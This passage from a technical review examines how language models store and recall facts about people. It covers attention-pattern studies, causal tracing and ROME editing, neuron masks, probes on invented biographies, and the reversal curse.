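Zucchet and colleagues state three limits of their attention measurements. The measurements ignore value vectors, so attention to a name would mean nothing if the value vectors there were zero. They are also purely correlational and rely on a simplified picture of how the network works.

Ignoring the value vectors can also mislead in the other direction, because a small attention weight can still deliver a lot. The researchers mention that a model could make some progress before its recall circuit forms if the values of the name tokens were larger. An attention weight of 0.02 on a content vector 30 times as long delivers as much as a weight of 0.6 on the original one (author's arithmetic). Multiplying each content vector by its attention weight and recording the length of the result at each checkpoint, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT, would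 show whether this happens without further training.

The simplified picture is why their main results cover only the first layer for name grouping and the last for extraction, although they also plotted the other layers. Averaging over heads also hides how attention to the name is distributed among them. With eight heads, the average rises from 0.1 to 0.2 whether one head goes from 0.1 to 0.9 while the others stay at 0.1, or all eight go from 0.1 to 0.2.

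Name grouping shows why it is risky to infer a purpose from an attention pattern. High attention from "field" to "Nora" and "Idris" probably appears too early in training to be a step towards recalling facts about Nora, although it looks like one. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that it helps to predict the next template, but they leave open how. The model may have to determine whether the name is complete, because a surname follows "Idris" while a phrase such as "was born in" follows "field". A head that detects a first and a middle name earlier in the sentence could help distinguish these cases without identifying anyone. Later in training, the same attention could help to identify Nora, with no visible change in the pattern.

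Researchers could separate the two uses by zeroing the grouping heads at successive checkpoints. The early models should then get worse at predicting template words, and only the later ones should also get worse at predicting attribute values.

### What attention patching adds

Changing attention patterns by patching speeds up or slows down learning, which answers the objection that the evidence is only correlational. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with borrowed attention weights, patching tests whether attention is useful for learning, not whether it explains a particular answer.

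Their point that attention and the rest of a network depend on each other also applies here. When Zucchet and colleagues replaced a model's attention patterns partway through training, the loss often jumped, as one would expect if the value vectors had adapted to the old patterns. This is a reason to trust the runs that used borrowed patterns from the first training step onward more.

The borrowed patterns may also carry information about stored facts, as well as directions about where to read. This is an inference from the experiment's design, and the researchers did not test it. At each layer, the reference checkpoint computes its patterns from its residual stream, which includes whatever its trained feed-forward layers have added. Suppose that these layers have stored Nora's birthplace in South America, and that a head in a later layer gives "born" a weight of 0.3 for people from South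 America and 0.1 for everyone else. The second model could learn a value vector for "born" that favours South American cities. The model would then favour those cities more strongly for Nora than for Daniel without having stored anything about either person.

Leaked birthplaces can't explain the main result, though, because the patterns improve most during the plateau, when the reference model's predictions show almost no knowledge of anyone's attributes. Such a leak would matter mainly for checkpoints saved after the plateau. Earlier patterns might still help the second model tell people apart, if the reference model's feed-forward layers already respond differently to Nora and Daniel. To rule this out, researchers could average each template's patterns over many people whose names have the same number of tokens, and give the second model the averages. The heads would still read from the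 name, but the patterns would be the same for everyone.

Patching also replaces the patterns of all 64 heads at once. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore shows the formation of some attention-based circuit, not necessarily of the extraction heads they had proposed. The harmful patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 probably include name grouping already, so something else probably improves during the plateau. Extraction is the obvious candidate, since attention from the answer position to the name rises at the right time. The heads that carry the attribute type to the answer position are another candidate. Patching one layer at a time would help to decide between them.

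### Does attention go to the most informative words?

If attention followed information, a pattern would at least show which words the model relies on to narrow down the answer. The one-layer theory of Wang and colleagues predicts something close to this. They calculate a diversity index for each token s, which is meant to be high for tokens that occur with many different answers and low for tokens that restrict the answer to a few:

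index(s) = C − k · ( Σₒ [ln P(s|o) + (1/L) · ln P(o)]² )^(1/4)

P(s|o) is the probability of the token in a sentence whose answer is o, P(o) is how common that answer is, L is the length of the input, and C and k are constants. The theory predicts high attention for tokens with a low index. Wang and colleagues checked this in one-layer models with and without the softmax, and in both cases the correlation between attention and the index was below −0.8.

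That is a close fit, and the index comes from the training data alone, without any measurement of the model. But the formula does not measure only how narrowly a token restricts the answer. Take four equally common cities, leave out the P(o) term, and set C to 0 and k to 1. Three kinds of token then have these values (author's arithmetic):

| Token | How often it appears | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Common word | In 90% of sentences, whatever the city | −0.46 |
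| Name | In 50% of sentences about Lima, 0.1% of those about each other city | −3.46 |
| Rare, uninformative word | In 0.1% of sentences, whatever the city | −3.72 |

The rare word provides no information about the city, yet it has the lowest index and should receive the most attention. The index mixes rarity with informativeness, and in biographies the parts of a name are both rare and informative. We therefore can't tell from the correlation whether attention depends on rarity or informativeness.

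It also cannot show that a model has stored any facts about Nora. The index belongs to a token, so "Whitfield" has the same index for everyone with that surname, including people whose facts the model never learned. And because the index depends only on the training data, it stays the same throughout training, so it can describe where attention ends up but not how attention shifts from template words to names. Wang and colleagues add that their theory does not yet explain attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention without being informative, much like the separators in BERT.

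The evidence from models with many layers is more limited. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-160M on either one or five biographies per person. The model trained on one got the first token of the answer right in 15 per cent of new wordings, compared with 95 per cent for the model trained on five. The model trained on five also gave the name more attention in an example biography. The researchers say this is because each template word occurs with more answers and so draws less attention. However, the attention figures are averages across layers, so they don't show which heads changed. The researchers also didn't alter the attention to test whether accuracy would change too.

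Wang and colleagues also used attention to limit forgetting when a model trains on new people. They prompted the model with short snippets from the new biographies and mixed the text it generated into the training data. In one comparison using Pythia-160M, first-token accuracy on the original people was 56 per cent when snippets were chosen for their high attention and 19 per cent when they were chosen at random. Attention evidently picks out words that are good at eliciting stored facts. However, a simpler rule, such as always choosing the name, might work as well, and a comparison with random snippets can't rule that out.

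## Can a fact about a person be located in particular weights?

Attention patterns can show that a model has begun to attend to Nora's name, but not which of its weights hold "Lima". The usual answer is the feed-forward layers, acting at the last token of her name. This answer treats a feed-forward layer as an associative memory, a kind of memory that Kohonen and Anderson described in 1972.

### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

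Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the output of a feed-forward layer at one position as

m = W_proj · σ(W_fc · x)

Here x is the vector at that position (rescaled, and with the attention output already added), W_fc is the layer's first matrix, σ is its non-linear function and W_proj is its second matrix. Each number that σ produces belongs to one neuron. Together these numbers form a key, k = σ(W_fc · x), and the second matrix turns the key into a stored output, W_proj · k. (These keys are unrelated to the keys that attention heads compute.)

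One matrix can hold several pairs of keys and outputs because the pairs can simply be added together. If key k₁ should give output v₁ and key k₂ should give v₂, then

W_proj = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

where each term is a grid of products, with a row for each entry of the output and a column for each neuron.

Suppose a layer has three neurons. At the last token of a full name, the first responds to "Nora", the second to "Daniel" and the third to "Whitfield". Nora Idris Whitfield then has the key (1, 0, 1) and Daniel Idris Whitfield has (0, 1, 1). If the output consists only of a score for Lima and a score for Oslo, the sum of the two pairs is:

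| | Neuron 1 ("Nora") | Neuron 2 ("Daniel") | Neuron 3 ("Whitfield") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Oslo | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Nora's key gives Lima a score of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and Oslo a score of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The scores are reversed for Daniel. The right city scores higher for both people, although their shared surname also adds a point to the wrong city.

Someone who says that Nora's birthplace is "stored in" the first neuron could mean four different things, and in this tiny memory all four are true:

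- **Readable from:** the neuron is active for Nora and silent for Daniel, so its activity reveals which city to expect.
- **Necessary for:** without it, Nora's two scores tie at 1.
- **Sufficient for:** on its own it gives Lima 1 and Oslo 0.
- **Editable at:** changing its outgoing weights can change Nora's city without changing Daniel's.

Real layers are much more crowded. Nichani and colleagues prove that a square matrix acting on vectors with d entries can store about d² pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the keys point in random, overlapping directions. If all keys were at right angles, it could store only d. For d = 512, that is about 262,000 pairs instead of 512 (author's arithmetic). The proof requires every key to have its own output, which isn't true of people who share a birthplace, so the figure doesn't apply to the biographies. But it illustrates how dense storage makes every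 weight a sum of contributions from many different facts.

Crowding may explain why one attempt to read such a memory failed. Nanda and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse-engineer how early feed-forward layers look up which sport an athlete plays, but could not break the lookup into steps readable at the level of individual neurons. The steps in the three-neuron memory are readable because each neuron responds to one name. If each neuron responded to hundreds of unrelated names, its activity would mean little by itself, even though the sum over all neurons still gave the right sport. The failure is therefore not evidence that the lookup happens elsewhere.

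### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find which layers matter. Researchers using this method add noise to the name in a prompt, restore one internal vector saved from a normal run, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Choe and colleagues later applied the method to 17 models.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports average results over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the original vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

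The 8.7 points are evidence only that useful information has arrived by layer 15, not that layer 15 supplied the fact, because a vector in the residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added. So Meng and colleagues ran a second test, in which they restored a vector but froze the feed-forward outputs at that position in their noisy state. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers now had no effect, but restoring them in higher layers still did. Freezing the attention outputs instead made no such difference. This is better evidence that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network add something essential.

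Even so, the method identifies a region of the network rather than particular weights. Researchers usually restore the outputs of five or ten neighbouring layers together, and they measure activations, which depend on the weights of all earlier layers.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test the weights directly, Meng and colleagues tried to overwrite facts with a method they call Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It has three steps. First, they have the model read the person's name after 50 short random openings, and average the keys at the last token of the name. Next, they search for an output vector that would make the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "[name] is a". Finally, they change W_proj in a single layer so that this key produces this output:

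Ŵ = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ is proportional to the difference between the desired output and the current one. C is a measure of which keys are common in a sample of Wikipedia text, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks the change along directions shared by the keys of many other names.

The three-neuron memory shows why the choice of weights matters. To change Nora's birthplace from Lima to Oslo, one could lower the weight from neuron 1 to Lima by 1 and raise its weight to Oslo by 1. Nora's scores become 1 for Lima and 2 for Oslo, and Daniel's stay the same because neuron 1 doesn't activate for him. Changing the "Whitfield" neuron's weights instead would have affected both people's scores.

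On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. That figure alone proves little, since ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 per cent. Meng and colleagues rely more on a harder test with false statements, where they report that ROME's edits carried over to new wordings and left other subjects alone, while competing methods did well on only one of the two. Such an edit clearly affects something the model uses for recall. But after the edit in the example, the "Whitfield" neuron still adds a point to Lima's score. The new answer scores higher, but the old fact has not been erased, so an edit can work somewhere other than where the original fact was.

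### Editing works in most layers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing finds the best place to edit a fact. They separately traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine layers, and scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

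The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well editing that layer changed the fact. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9 changed them without difficulty.

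A weakness of the test is that average editing success was above 96 per cent in every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer was probably the difference between the last layer and the rest. However, Hase and colleagues report the same result with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, so the high success rates are less likely to explain all of it.

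"Does Localization Inform Editing?" also tests an editing task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. In this task, called Fact Forcing, noise is added to the name and the edit has to restore the true answer. Tracing results were related to editing success in this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

The residual stream makes these findings less surprising. Every layer adds to the same vector, so a new contribution in layer 17 can outweigh one from layer 5, provided that later attention heads still read it. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. Successful edits across many layers are consistent with that conjecture, but they undermine using tracing to pick a layer for editing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still used tracing on Gemma-2-2B to choose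 layers 3 to 10 for editing. It also compared eight groups of layers directly on 1,000 facts, which is the kind of check needed given Hase and colleagues' results.

### Putting old weights back

Another kind of experiment combines weights from different checkpoints. Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers on random bit sequences, then replaced all the sequences with new ones. Their one-layer models forgot the first set while learning the second. They then built a hybrid with the feed-forward weights from just before the switch and the attention weights from the end of training. Without further training, the hybrid predicted the first set better than chance.

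The attention weights came from a model that could no longer recall those sequences, so the old feed-forward weights must have supplied at least part of what the model had lost. The result doesn't depend on noise or an artificial edit. But the swap replaces all the feed-forward weights at once, so it can't show where any single sequence is stored. Because recall was only above chance, it's also unclear how much the old attention weights had contributed, either by storing content themselves or by putting it in a form that the old feed-forward weights could use.

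### Different neurons for different questions

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched for much smaller sets of components. They asked about each fact in several formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. A database would consult the same entry each time. (They also found that facts often emerge at different points in training for different formats.)

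For each pair of fact and format, they trained a mask, a list of zeros and ones that selects attention heads and individual feed-forward neurons. The training objective rewards four properties:

1. Removing the selected components makes the model lose the fact in that format.
2. When placeholder characters such as "xx" replace the name in the prompt, restoring the activations of the selected components brings the answer back.
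3. Neither intervention affects other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.
4. The set is as small as possible.

The researchers used five wordings per format to train a mask and two others to evaluate it. They also kept the masks for one fact from overlapping, so no component could serve two formats.

The representative results concern the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B. Removing the selected components lowered accuracy on the target pair by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format, and changed accuracy on everything else by at most 8 per cent. Restoring their activations recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the accuracy lost when placeholders replaced the name. OLMo-2-13B and two Gemma 2 models showed a similar pattern, though the drops ranged from 10 to 93 per cent in the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

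One of the five datasets is about people, specifically musicians and the instruments they play. The researchers scored each attempt to remove a fact from 0 (the target disappears and nothing else changes) to 1, so lower scores are better. In Gemma-2-9B, facts about musicians averaged 0.25, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for the other datasets, and in OLMo-2-13B they averaged 0.23, compared with 0.13 to 0.17. In OLMo-2-7B, facts about musicians were no harder to separate than the rest. The main results may therefore somewhat overstate how cleanly facts about people can be removed.

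### Whether the search has found a storage site

A search over hundreds of thousands of neurons may always find some set with the desired properties. To address this, Elhelo and colleagues evaluate each mask on wordings and facts that the search did not use. This shows that the masks do not depend on the exact prompts used to find them, but not that the model stores the fact in the selected neurons.

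Suppose that removing neuron A lowers the score of the right answer by 2 for Nora and by 1 for Daniel. Removing neuron B lowers Nora's score by 1 but raises Daniel's by 1, because B had been working against his right answer. Removing both lowers Nora's score by 3 and leaves Daniel's unchanged. Together the neurons look like a store for Nora's birthplace, although each one affects both people's scores. No rewording of the question would remove this effect, because it reflects what the two neurons do.

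A second difficulty comes from the third property in the list. If the model also had a shared store that served every format, removing it would damage them all, so the objective would steer the search away from it. Elhelo and colleagues argue that a shared store with a separate readout for each format cannot explain their results, because removing a readout should harm every fact in that format and removing the store should harm the fact in every format, and neither happened. They show that some components matter for a particular combination of fact and format, but their argument does not rule out a shared store that works alongside those components, especially for formats in which the target drops by only 29 per cent.

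The overlap between masks is more informative when the search is free to reuse components. When the researchers repeated the search without keeping the masks separate, two masks for the same fact still shared only about 5 per cent of their combined neurons on average. Random sets of neurons from the same layers would share 0.4 per cent, so there may be a small common core. But the specificity requirement still applied, and it discourages overlap by design.

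Two further checks would help. The first is to run the search again from a different starting point, which should select largely the same neurons if the search had found the one place where a fact is stored. The second is to run it on two arbitrary halves of the wordings of a single format. If it found separate neurons for each half, finding separate neurons for different formats would mean much less. Elhelo and colleagues suggest a related test, in which the search excludes the neurons it has already found and looks for another set that works equally well. They acknowledge that they don't know how many such sets exist for each fact.

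The selected components are also "necessary" only in a narrow sense. For facts about which country a landmark is in, removing them lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when it answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 per cent when it first reasoned step by step. The model could still retrieve many of the facts in another way. The method takes about five GPU-hours per fact, so repeating it at every checkpoint would be practical only for a small sample of people.

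### Whole layers or single neurons

How precisely a fact can be located also depends on the size of the components researchers examine. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of whole feed-forward layers and attention heads with circuits made of individual neurons. They used five models and six tasks, including addition, logic problems and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of components that an attribution method ranked most important. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its lists.

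| | Layers and heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's list that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra harm from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The larger pieces recur from example to example but serve every task about equally. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared were feed-forward layers. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that delete whole layers. If zeroing ten feed-forward layers damages recall of facts about Mark Messier, those layers may be doing work that many tasks need, as well as supplying facts about him.

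The neurons are specific to the task but vary between examples. This variation could be evidence that particular neurons store particular facts, because two science questions require different facts and should use different neurons. It could also be noise in the attribution method. Li and Subramani tried a second attribution method, and the circuits the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits for different tasks under the first method had a higher average overlap, 0.56. Both figures are for layers and heads. None of the six tasks asks for facts about people, so these results don't show which explanation applies to Nora's birthplace.

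### Storage in attention

The cross-architecture comparison by Choe and colleagues found a larger role for early attention in Qwen models, but it also found exceptions within model families. Blocking early attention did the most damage in Llama-3.2-3B, while blocking early feed-forward layers did the most in Llama-3.1-8B. Early attention had a strong effect in GPT-2 Large but not in the smaller GPT-2 models. Where an intervention has its largest effect therefore varies even between models of similar design. Choe and colleagues examined differences in architecture and in how models split names into tokens, but the cause remains unclear.

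*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to ROME, found that the earliest attention layers had a strong causal effect at the last name token in GPT-J. It attributed this effect to the model combining the name's tokens, not to the storage of facts, so the Qwen results may not reflect storage either.

Attention can store facts in principle. Nichani and colleagues prove that a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer can recall every fact in their task if either part is large enough. The number of weights in that part has to grow in proportion to the number of facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. If attention stores the facts, the associative memory is in the matrices that determine what a head copies, so attending to a name already produces the answers. If the feed-forward layer stores them, attention only has to deliver the subject and the relation.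 The layer then also needs at least as many neurons as there are facts with the same answer, again ignoring logarithmic factors. In the default biographies that would be about 640 neurons, because 64,000 people share 100 majors (author's arithmetic).

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not which of them training would produce. Capacity doesn't force the biography model to use one part or the other either, since both could well have room for the facts. Its population contains about 59 bits of information per person, or 3.8 million bits in total. Nguyen and colleagues measured a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter in their models. At that rate, between a twelfth and a sixth of the biography model's 44 million parameters would be enough to store all the information (author's arithmetic).

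### Answers inside the representation of a name

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the vector for a subject already contains all the answers about that subject, added together. Nora's vector would contain Lima, her employer and her university, and Daniel's would contain Oslo and his other attribute values. The feed-forward layer would only select the component that fits the question, in the same way for everyone, so it may not store facts about individuals.

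They prove that such an arrangement needs only a small feed-forward layer and subject vectors whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of subjects. The total parameter count is about the same as in other arrangements, because the table of subject vectors now holds the facts. To see whether training finds this solution, they trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with randomly assigned answers for up to 16 relations. Vectors with 128 entries were enough to store all the answers when training could adjust them, but 16 relations required at least 512 entries when they froze the vectors at random values.

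In their most direct test, the researchers froze a trained model, invented a new set of facts, and replaced the subject vectors with ones that encoded the new answers in the same way. The old feed-forward layer then answered many questions about the new facts correctly, without any training on them. A layer that stored facts as key-value pairs would have kept giving the old answers or failed altogether.

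The account also predicts which mistakes a model makes when its vectors are too short. In models with too little capacity, 78 to 84 per cent of errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. The adapted biographies would be a good place to look for such errors, because birthplace and current location come from the same list of cities. If a model was asked for Nora's birthplace and gave her current location more often than chance, it would be making this kind of mistake.

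The account is harder to apply to real names. In the experiments, every subject is a single token with its own vector, which training can fill with facts. Nora's name consists of several tokens that she shares with other people, so she has no such vector. Some earlier layer has to write "Lima" into the residual stream at "field", and that layer could well be a feed-forward layer acting as a key-value memory. Ravfogel and colleagues allow for this and suggest that in real models the structure may form in intermediate layers. Both accounts could then be true, with early layers storing the facts and later ones selecting among them.

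Their evidence from five pretrained models is correlational. They trained linear probes to predict the first token of an answer from the vector at the last token of a subject's name. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For people, the score reached 0.69 at the best layer. It was already 0.44 before the first layer, where the vector contains only the last token of the name. Much of the score must therefore come from surnames and common answers, and only the rise from 0.44 to 0.69 can reflect what the model has added about the person.

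### Which sense of "stored in" each method supports

| Method | Sense it supports | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Readable from | Applies to activations; the model may not use what the probe reads |
| Causal tracing (Meng and colleagues) | Partly sufficient for; with frozen feed-forward outputs, also necessary for the recovery | Identifies a range of layers, not weights |
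| Rank-one editing (Meng and colleagues; Hase and colleagues) | Editable at | Works in nearly every layer tested, wherever the original fact is |
| Swapping old feed-forward weights back in (Nguyen and colleagues) | Partly sufficient for | Applies to all stored sequences together |
| Optimised masks (Elhelo and colleagues) | Necessary and sufficient for | Holds for one question format; other sets of neurons may work equally well |
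| New subject vectors with a frozen feed-forward layer (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Subject vectors are sufficient for new facts, given a trained selector | One-layer models in which each subject is a single token |

Probes and edits are therefore the weakest guides to where a fact is. The weight swap comes closest to locating storage in the ordinary sense, because restoring old weights restores lost content, but it does this for a whole training set at once. To test a fact about one person, researchers could train two copies of a model on data that differed only in Nora's birthplace, then transfer small groups of weights from one copy to the other until the answer changed. If many unrelated groups could each change the answer, Nora's birthplace would have no single location in the weights.

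## Where do behavioural tests and internal evidence disagree?

Asking a model where Nora Idris Whitfield was born is much easier than finding the weights that hold the answer. If the model correctly replies "Lima", it can produce the fact under that kind of prompt, but it might fail a different question about the same fact. If it replies "Oslo", it may have stored nothing about her, or it may have stored her birthplace in a form that the question doesn't elicit. Researchers have compared different kinds of prompt with one another and with probes, and the results often conflict.

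### Reciting a biography and answering questions about it

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked them the same questions about the other half. The fine-tuning teaches the question format, so unfamiliar phrasing can't explain wrong answers about the second half.

When each person had one biography with the sentences in a fixed order, the models learned to recite it, predicting the first token of each attribute value correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they answered questions about that half almost perfectly but averaged only 9.7 per cent on the other half. More than half of that average came from birth dates (author's arithmetic), which always immediately followed the name. A model with 682 million parameters that saw every biography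 1,350 times did no better. But when each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy on the second half of the people rose to 96.6 per cent.

To find out why, the researchers trained linear probes on the vectors in the models' last layer as the models processed biographies. They probed the position just before each of the six attribute values. At the first position, the text so far includes the name but none of the values, so a successful probe there must rely on what the model associates with the name. The table compares probes at this position, scored on the first token of the value, with accuracy on questions averaged over all six attributes.

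| Biographies per person | Probe for birth city | Probe for employer | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 5.9% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| One, random order | 19.2% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Same wording in five random orders | 58.0% | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 44.6% | 5.5% | 41% |
| Five wordings, random order | 100% | 99.9% | 96.6% |

In the first row, the accuracy of the probe for the employer stays near chance until the word just before the employer's name, then jumps to almost 100 per cent. The model has stored the employer as the continuation of a particular text, so it relies on everything that came before, including the birth date and the university. A question that gives only the person's name doesn't provide that context. Shuffling the sentences makes this strategy unreliable, because any attribute may come first and only the person's name always precedes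 it.

The score in the second row probably comes mostly from biographies where the probed attribute happens to come next, so the model is about to recite it anyway. With a random order, this happens in one biography out of six. Those biographies alone would give a score of 18 to 19 per cent (author's arithmetic), so the name by itself contributed very little.

A linear probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore tried probes that could also make small adjustments to the attention weights, but accuracy did not rise significantly. They also probed the models on inputs that contained only a person's name. Probe accuracy closely tracked accuracy on questions, which suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions about a person only if earlier training has already tied that person's attributes to their name.

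This can also happen when Nora's own biography doesn't vary. When the researchers mixed questions about half the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 per cent, even though each person had only one fixed biography. In another experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with varied biographies and left everyone else's text unchanged. Accuracy on the others rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, and the probes detected their attributes more directly at their names. How a model stores facts about one person therefore depends partly on how it was trained on text about other people.

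Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, 2026) found the same effect of mixing in questions when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an already trained model, on 10,000 invented people. Accuracy on people without training questions was 35.9 per cent when the model was trained on biographies first and questions afterwards, and 74.7 per cent when the two were mixed. In the two-stage model, accuracy was lower for attributes further from the name, falling from 78.9 per cent for birth dates, which came first, to 16.4 per cent for employers, which came fifth.

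They also applied a probe trained on question activations to biography activations. For the two-stage model, the probe did much worse on a sentence about someone's job when the rest of the biography up to that point preceded it. When the sentence stood alone, the difference was under 10 percentage points. The preceding text, more than the question format, seems to separate what the model stored from what the question asks for, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation. The work has not been peer reviewed, and these probe results cover only one attribute.

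### How much variation is enough?

Zucchet and colleagues found that random sentence order was crucial in biographies that repeat the full name in every sentence, while the wording needed only some variety. Their ablation changed the number of templates available for each person's biographies but not the total number in the dataset, which they believe also matters. It also tested only the model's behaviour, so the claim that variation leads models to encode a person's attributes at the name rests on Allen-Zhu and Li's probes.

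Allen-Zhu and Li's probes suggest that shuffling sentences is not always necessary. For models trained on five wordings of each biography with the sentences in a fixed order, repeating the full name in every sentence raised the accuracy of the employer probe at the first position from 5.5 to 98.1 per cent. Zucchet and colleagues, however, found shuffling crucial when names were repeated. The length of training may explain the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li's models went through their biographies hundreds of times, whereas a default run in Zucchet and colleagues' study contains about 32 biographies of each person. A fixed order might slow the learning of name-based recall without preventing it.

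### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

Changing the direction of a question can matter even more than changing its wording. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It identified a parent 79 per cent of the time, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. They then asked it for the child of each parent it had named, as in "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" GPT-4 gave the right answer at least once in ten attempts for only 33 per cent of the pairs.

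This comparison is suggestive but not controlled. GPT-4's developers may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals, and its training text probably mentioned the celebrity before the parent far more often than the reverse. So Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the name and description in the same order. When given the descriptions, the model supplied the name for 96.7 per cent of those that had come before the name in training and for none of those that had come after it.

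Accuracy can miss partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities. The correct name was no more probable than a random one. The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training stored.

The account of feed-forward layers as associative memories offers a reason. Suppose that the biographies also named people's mothers, and that Nora's mother is Ada Quill Brandt. Training on "Nora Idris Whitfield's mother is Ada Quill Brandt" adds a pair to the weights:

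W = v(Ada) · k(Nora)ᵀ

Here k(Nora) is the key that the model computes from Nora's name, and v(Ada) is an output that raises the score of Ada's name. If a question mentions Ada instead, the memory returns

W · k(Ada) = v(Ada) · [k(Nora)ᵀ k(Ada)]

The bracketed number measures how similar the two keys are and is close to zero for unrelated names. Even if it were large, the output would favour "Ada", not "Nora". Answering the reverse question requires a separate pair, v(Nora) · k(Ada)ᵀ, which training on this sentence never creates because the model never has to predict Nora's name after reading Ada's (author's derivation). *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) mentions a similar gradient-based explanation. While a model learns to predict B from A, B's tokens are not yet in the context, so the update doesn't change how the model processes them as input.

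If this is right, a model should pass the reverse test once training makes it predict in that direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) improved models' performance on reversal tests by also training them on text in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which training on facts in both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. It attributes reversal failures to left-to-right training rather than to a misunderstanding of inverse relations.

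A model that answers questions about a fact in both directions has not necessarily stored it as one fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models trained to fill in masked words on four reversal benchmarks. The models answered reverse questions only if training had explicitly made them predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. Distances between internal representations and results from linear probes were more consistent with two separate entries, one for each direction, than with a single shared one. This internal evidence is correlational, and the researchers call their mechanistic study minimal. However, they could not have raised the question of whether the model stores one entry or two from behavioural tests.

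One result suggests that the curse does not follow from left-to-right prediction alone. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data of a billion-parameter model using a recipe they call the identity bridge. Success on reversals such as husband and wife rose from almost zero to 50 per cent. They also prove that a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts with this recipe. In terms of the equation above, the recipe must somehow connect a name's role as an output with its role as a key, which ordinary training on forward facts leaves separate.

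Models trained to use text on both sides of a gap can also have trouble retrieving facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model similar to BERT on their biographies, and the only questions it answered well were about birth dates and majors. For a birth city such as "Bellevue, WA", it could fill in "Bellevue" from "WA" and "WA" from "Bellevue", so it had little need to link either one to the person.

Most facts in the biographies can't be reversed into a question with a single right answer. "Who was born in Lima?", for example, has about 80 right answers among the 64,000 people in the default population (author's arithmetic). *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes more generally that swapping A and B is not always a valid inversion. A fair test on this population would list all six of Nora's attributes and ask for her name.

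### Facts that models recognise but can't recall

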